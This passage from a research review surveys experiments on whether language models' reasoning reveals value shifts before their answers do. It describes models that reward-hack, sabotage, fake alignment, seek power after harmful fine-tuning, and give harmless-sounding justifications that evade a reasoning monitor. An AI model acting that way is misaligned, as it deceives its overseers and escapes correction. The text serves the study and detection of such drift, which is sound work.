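Stated reasons can help a tester choose what to vary. Suppose the coded answers show that the new version mentions the patient's request less often than the old one did and the ward's reputation more often. The tester can build four variants, with and without the request and with and without a risk to the ward's reputation, and ask each version about each variant 100 times. That takes 400 answers per version instead of 102,400. These should be new answers, because the ones used to form the hypothesis can't also be used to confirm it.

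If the request's weight has fallen along with its mentions, the new version does rely on it less. If the weight is the same, the new version has probably only changed how it explains itself, as the version that learned to write shorter answers did.

The list should also include features that neither version mentions, such as the patient's gender, age and wealth, to catch hidden influences like wealth in the bake-sale question. A tester can reuse a standard set of these for every pair of versions. If one of these features gains weight in the new version but never appears in its answers, the values have changed in a way that reading the version's reasons would not have revealed.

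## When training changes a model, does its reasoning show it before its answers do?

Measuring weights can confirm that a change in stated reasons was real, but not that the reasons changed before the verdicts did. To see which changes first, researchers can alter a model, for example by training it on harmful advice, and compare its reasoning with its answers. Several teams have done this, mostly for harmful behaviour rather than moral verdicts, with conflicting results. In one experiment, the reasoning was often worse than the answers. In another, the reasoning still looked fine after the model had changed a great deal, and in a third, reasoning and answers changed together.

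### Bad reasoning before a good answer

The most encouraging result comes from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A model learned to cheat for rewards while training on coding tasks, then became *misaligned*, meaning it acted against the intentions of the people who build and use it. It misbehaved in six tests, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was not.

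Given 100 of these misaligned responses, a tester who read only the answers would catch between 20 and 60 of them, while one who also read the reasoning would catch all 100. If misbehaviour is rare, the first tester could miss it entirely.

But the reasoning came first only within each response. The remaining misaligned responses ended in bad answers, so the model's answers had also changed by the time anyone tested it. To show that reasoning gives an early warning, researchers would need to find a copy of the model from earlier in training whose reasoning had changed but whose answers had not.

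MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the model more safety training on chat-style questions. Its answers to such questions then looked aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. So training can repair the behaviour that testers usually look at and leave the rest unchanged. Safety training that rewards good answers and ignores the reasoning might produce a similar gap between answers and reasoning.

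### A changed model with normal reasoning

Kaplan's own experiment had the opposite result. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He trained one copy only on correct answers. For the others, he replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones.

He then asked every copy whether it would take opportunities to gain more resources, access or influence than its task required, a subject unrelated to medicine. He used 30 such questions in six wordings each, and every copy answered each wording twice. A second model labelled an answer as aligned only if the copy declined the opportunity.

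The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each copy's share of aligned answers and that of the copy trained on correct advice. The last column shows how far each copy's internal activity had shifted in a direction associated with seeking power, as a percentage of the shift in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Answers with reasoning on | Answers with reasoning off | Internal reading |
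|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the answers did not change detectably until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Kaplan calculates that any change at 75% was probably smaller than 3 points. With reasoning off, the same copy gave aligned answers 30 points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

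If the written reasoning gave early warning, it should have looked worse at 75%, when the model had changed but its usual answers had not. Kaplan had the second model label the end of the reasoning behind each answer the same way it labeled the answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Aligned reasoning | Aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| 75% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% |

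At 75%, aligned reasoning had fallen by 2.3 points. With about 350 replies from each copy, that is only about 1.5 standard errors, even if every reply is treated as independent. At 100%, the answers had changed more than the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have underestimated the change. Aligned reasoning led to a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies, while misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 5.

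This is evidence against one early signal, the model writing down bad intentions before it acts on them. It is weaker evidence against a justification shift, because the label records only whether the reasoning is aligned, not which reasons it contains. Suppose one copy declines extra access because its task doesn't require it, and another declines because the administrators might find out. Both could count as aligned, although the second reason would stop applying if nobody was watching. Kaplan offers other researchers the text of most replies on request. If they can also get the reasoning, they could sort the reasons into categories and check whether the mix changed between 0% and 75%.

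### An early signal with reasoning switched off

If Kaplan's copies had been successive releases of one model, a tester would have detected the change at the 50% version with reasoning switched off, but only at the 90% version with it on. The early signal appeared in the answers, but only with reasoning off, a setting many testers don't use.

The internal readings also gave early warning, but they are harder to interpret. Training on correct advice alone did not make the model behave worse, yet it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it. A tester would therefore need access to the model's internals and a matched copy trained on harmless data to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the 20% reading in the first row of the table is not clearly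 above the noise.

Reasoning made every copy more aligned, which put its answers further from the boundary and made them harder to flip. This could explain part of the difference between the two settings. The log-odds from the nurse example give a rough check. With reasoning off, aligned answers fell from 87.8% at 0% harmful to about 57% at 75%, a drop of 1.7 in log-odds. With reasoning on, they started at 96.6%, and the same drop in log-odds would have taken them to about 84%. Kaplan found a fall of 1.2 points instead of 12. Distance from the boundary can therefore explain some of the difference but not most of it, though the calculation treats 30 questions as if they were one.

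Reasoning must also have had another effect, and a small amount was enough to produce it. In another experiment, Kaplan cut the model's reasoning short. With no reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave aligned answers 21 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice. After 256 tokens of reasoning, which is a few sentences, the difference was 5 points. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the difference from 23 points to 15, although that result is less certain.

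Kaplan suggests two explanations besides distance from the boundary. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. If so, even a row of dots moves the model partly back towards how it behaves after reasoning. Or thinking a question through may let the model's original safety training override what it learned later, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than dots.

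The results come from two small models, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has no separate reasoning phase. Its answers changed much as Qwen's did with reasoning off, by 19 points when 75% of the training data was harmful. Kaplan trained most copies only once and deliberately used unusually bad data to change them. He also measured dispositions, such as willingness to take more access than a task needs, which may not change in the same way as verdicts on promises and harms.

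Kaplan's handling of unfinished replies may also have hidden some of the change. The fine-tuned copies often ran out of tokens before answering, and he discarded those replies and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a difference of about 4 points was detectable at 75%. Bad answers seem to have been more common after the longest reasoning, so discarding those replies loses some of the evidence.

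### Harmless-sounding justifications

Chua and colleagues (2025) found a result between these two. As Kaplan describes it, they trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning turned off, then turned the reasoning on for the tests. The model gave misaligned answers, but the reasoning before them often read like a harmless justification, and a second model monitoring that reasoning did not detect the misalignment.

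This agrees with Kaplan's result at 100%, where the answers were bad and much of the reasoning looked acceptable. Chua and colleagues trained only on data that was entirely correct or entirely harmful, so they could not see what happens in between. They also did not test the same model with reasoning off.

A harmless-sounding justification can still be a useful signal for someone comparing two versions. A tester only has to check whether the new version's reasons differ from the old one's, which is easier than the monitor's task of judging whether a piece of reasoning looked bad. If the old version warned about the dangers of a drug and the new one says that most people tolerate it well, the new sentence may not look suspicious by itself, but a comparison would reveal the change. In this experiment, however, the answers had already changed too.

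Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tracked a model's reasoning and answers through training. They used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, five habits. One was to comply with harmful requests, and the others were to prefer safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. They then took copies of the model from successive rounds of the ten-round training, gave them a list of principles that required the opposite behavior, and tested whether they followed it.

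They also measured *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. A judge model read the reasoning and scored it from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In one response, the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward. It played down the relevant principle by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

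Howe and Carroll report that the decline in genuine reasoning closely tracked the decline in the model's obedience to the principles. If reasons give early warning, the reasoning should have become motivated earlier, in rounds when the model was still following the principles.

This is the most direct comparison of timing among these studies, but it could easily have missed a small lead. Each experiment was run once, with about 60 questions. If a model follows the principles in half of 60 answers, that rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so sampling noise could hide a lead of one round.

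The design also failed to separate the reasons from the answers. In four of the five settings, the prompt asked the model which option it believed was correct before it went through the principles, so the explanation followed a provisional verdict. The judge could also see which option the reasoning favored, and it would probably score an argument for a forbidden option as motivated partly because the option was forbidden. A fairer test would use a measure of reasons that doesn't depend on the conclusion, such as how often each consideration appears.

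A tester who recorded only which principles the model mentioned might have seen no change, because the model kept referring to them while changing what it said they required. The tester would also have to record which option the model said each principle supported.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model may write down exactly the argument that led to its answer, and that argument may still be biased. In that case, a change in the stated reasons is informative because those reasons led to the answer, but the text may not look dishonest.

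### Do explanations follow a changing model?

These experiments used whatever reasoning the models wrote. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, to explain their answers, then checked whether the explanations stayed accurate as the models changed.

Here, an explanation is the model's prediction of how its own answer would change. The researchers gave the model a question containing a cue, such as a hint pointing to one option, and asked how its answer would change if they removed the cue. The correct reply might be that the answer would change to B, or that it would stay the same. They could check the model's prediction by removing the cue and asking the question again.

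They used three kinds of question. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions, and the cue was a hint. In the second, it judged people who had posted stories on a Reddit forum to ask whether they behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story. In the third, it decided whether to comply with a request, and the cue described the user's role, such as an assistant at a children's homework club.

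Guo and colleagues worked out the correct explanations from the original model's answers and used them as training examples throughout. But training also changes a model's behaviour, so some of these explanations soon became wrong for the model that was learning them. To limit this, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its original answers:

training loss = error in explanations + λ × distance from the original answers

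The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0, the model's answers can change freely. In the main experiment, λ was 1.

Even with the penalty, the answers changed somewhat, so an accurate explanation of the old behaviour was sometimes wrong for the new behaviour. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for the requests. This is surprising because every training example described the old behaviour. The model seems to have learned to base its explanations on its current dispositions instead of memorising the examples.

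Evidence from inside the model supports this interpretation. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a way that changed its answer to a hint question, its explanation tended to change too. The correlation between the two changes was 0.89 in the trained model and 0.20 in the original.

Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. On the hint questions, behaviour moved away from the original within the first 1,000 training steps, and the gap between explanations and behaviour widened after that. This is the worst outcome for a tester, because the model acts differently but still explains itself as if nothing had changed.

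A weak penalty was enough on the hint questions, where explanations began to follow the new behaviour once λ reached about 0.005. Guo and colleagues think what matters is that the training explanations remain mostly correct for the current model. In one test, they continually rewrote the training examples so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations followed its behaviour when that share was 70% or more, and became poor at 60% or less.

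But other results don't fit this account well. In a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, the effect disappeared if that set was too small, even though behaviour had changed less than in full training. Training in larger steps changed behaviour more, which should have weakened the effect, but the effect grew stronger. So nobody can yet predict whether a particular update will keep a model's explanations accurate.

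Developers usually train models on many things at once. To imitate this, Guo and colleagues added other training data that changed the model's behaviour, including warm, empathetic replies that made it more likely to agree with users. They did not supply explanations for the new behaviour, but the model's explanations still changed to match it. They also taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, and it correctly predicted the effect of a hint on 90.5% of those questions.

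### What an accurate explanation adds

When a model's explanations match its behaviour, they can reveal a change before its answer to the original question changes. In the nurse example, a tester could ask each version whether its answer would change if the patient had already finished her tablets. The old version would say no and the new one yes, so the tester would know that the model's reasons had changed even though both versions still told the nurse to inform the patient.

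However, the tester could ask both versions about the patient who has finished her tablets. That takes the same number of questions, and the result doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. A trained explanation of this kind saves work only if the altered case is hard to write. In an ordinary justification, though, the model can bring up a consideration that the tester had not thought of. Guo and colleagues did not test whether their training improves ordinary justifications.

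Most released models have probably not had this training. The original Qwen3-8B produced a correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time when given a few examples of the format. A correct explanation had to state both whether the answer would change and what it would be, so confusion about the format could account for some of the failures. In one test, the model repeated the hinted answer when it should have given the answer without the hint.

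A developer could include explanation training in every update and then ask each new version about the same set of cues. It may not have to rewrite the training examples each time. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen only 53% of the time, and Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best. But their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, and a change in accuracy between versions could be mistaken for a change in the model's reasons.

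### New reasons, same behaviour

The opposite error is also possible, when a model learns to give new reasons but behaves much as before. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution. The constitution's five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America.

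The copies learned the rules from constitutions that differed in the reasons they gave. The first gave none. In the second, the model was to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from American interests, for example on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

The researchers then asked the models to explain their choices of cheese and company. The second copy cited its constitution, and the third cited benefits to America. If these had been two releases of one model, a tester would have seen a very clear shift in justification.

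The difference in reasons had little effect on anything else the researchers measured. The copies performed about equally well on tests of honesty and ability. In a test where the model works as an agent and can cause harm, the first two copies acted harmfully somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the third did so about as often. This small difference could be chance, since there was only one training run per constitution.

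Learning the rules changed the models, but the reason attached to the rules made little difference. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely did, and they cheated less on one set of tasks.

The three copies also reacted similarly when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded them for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the copies gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, their rate was almost as high as the original model's.

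The copies' reasoning still differed from the original model's. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. So training on a constitution had a lasting effect on how the models justified harmful answers, but almost no lasting effect on how often they gave them.

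This result may not generalise far, because the experiment used one small model and the general tests were not designed around conflicts between the reasons, such as a case where honesty would damage American interests. The nurse example suggests that two models with the same rules but different reasons would disagree in such cases. Li and colleagues, who used midtraining, also found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to twist the rules. Even so, a tester who sees a new version begin to cite a written code should not assume that its values have changed to the same extent.

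Stated reasons can also change because the reasoning disappears. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes this in Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning. Over the last five saved copies, the share of school mathematics problems where the model wrote valid reasoning fell from 65.2% to 60.5%. When it did write valid reasoning, its answers remained 97% to 98% correct.

Something similar could produce a small false alarm in the nurse example. Suppose a model mentions the right to know in 80% of the answers that contain reasoning, and never in the others. If the share with reasoning falls from 65% to 60%, mentions fall from 52% to 48% of all answers, although the right matters as much as before. The tester should report how often each version's answers contain reasoning, and calculate the rate of mentions only from those answers.

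Developers who penalise a model for bad reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that merely looks good.

### What could reconcile the findings

The experiments differ in what the training changed, and that may explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Training that changed the model | Reasoning compared with answers |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Rewards for coding, which the model learned to obtain by cheating | Often worse than the answers |
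| Kaplan | Harmful medical answers without reasoning | About as good up to 75% harmful, better at 100% |
| Chua and colleagues | Harmful medical answers without reasoning | Often harmless-sounding before bad answers |
| Howe and Carroll | Rewards for unwanted answers, with reasoning on | Changed at about the same rate |

In the two experiments that trained models on answers without reasoning, the reasoning often looked better than the behaviour. In the two that used rewards, the reasoning changed as much as the answers or looked worse. Perhaps a change shows up first in the kind of text the training affected. The model that learned to cheat on coding probably reasoned while learning, so its reasoning could change too. Kaplan's model had no harmful reasoning to imitate. Kaplan proposes testing this by adding reasoning to the medical examples and checking whether the model still appears normal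 with reasoning on.

Later safety training may also matter. If a model's reasoning has changed and a developer then trains it to give good answers, the result could look like what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Kaplan did no further safety training after the harmful fine-tuning. The models also differed in size, and Chua and colleagues saw much weaker effects in a model with eight billion parameters than in one with 32 billion.

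Kaplan's second model judged whether the reasoning was aligned, while Howe and Carroll's judge scored whether it was genuine. Neither recorded which considerations the models cited, so in both experiments the models' justifications could have shifted before their answers did without anyone detecting it.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two copies of a model towards the same new moral verdicts, one on answers alone and one on answers with supporting reasoning. They would save many checkpoints of each copy during training and test every checkpoint on the same moral cases, with reasoning on and off. A single judge would record which considerations each response cited, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it. If the reasons changed before the verdicts only in the copy trained on reasoning, the kind of training would explain much of the disagreement. If the reasons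 changed first in both copies, Kaplan's labels probably missed a justification shift.

If verdicts and reasons change together, the one measured more precisely will still appear to move first, so a fair comparison would have to account for precision. In Kaplan's experiment, 30 questions could detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, but only changes of about 6.5 points or more with reasoning off. Researchers could use null tests to give both measures the same rate of false alarms, and report how much of its total change each has completed at every point. By that standard, Kaplan's internal readings and the answers with reasoning off moved together, since each had completed 71% of its full change at 75% harmful. The answers with reasoning on had completed about 10%.
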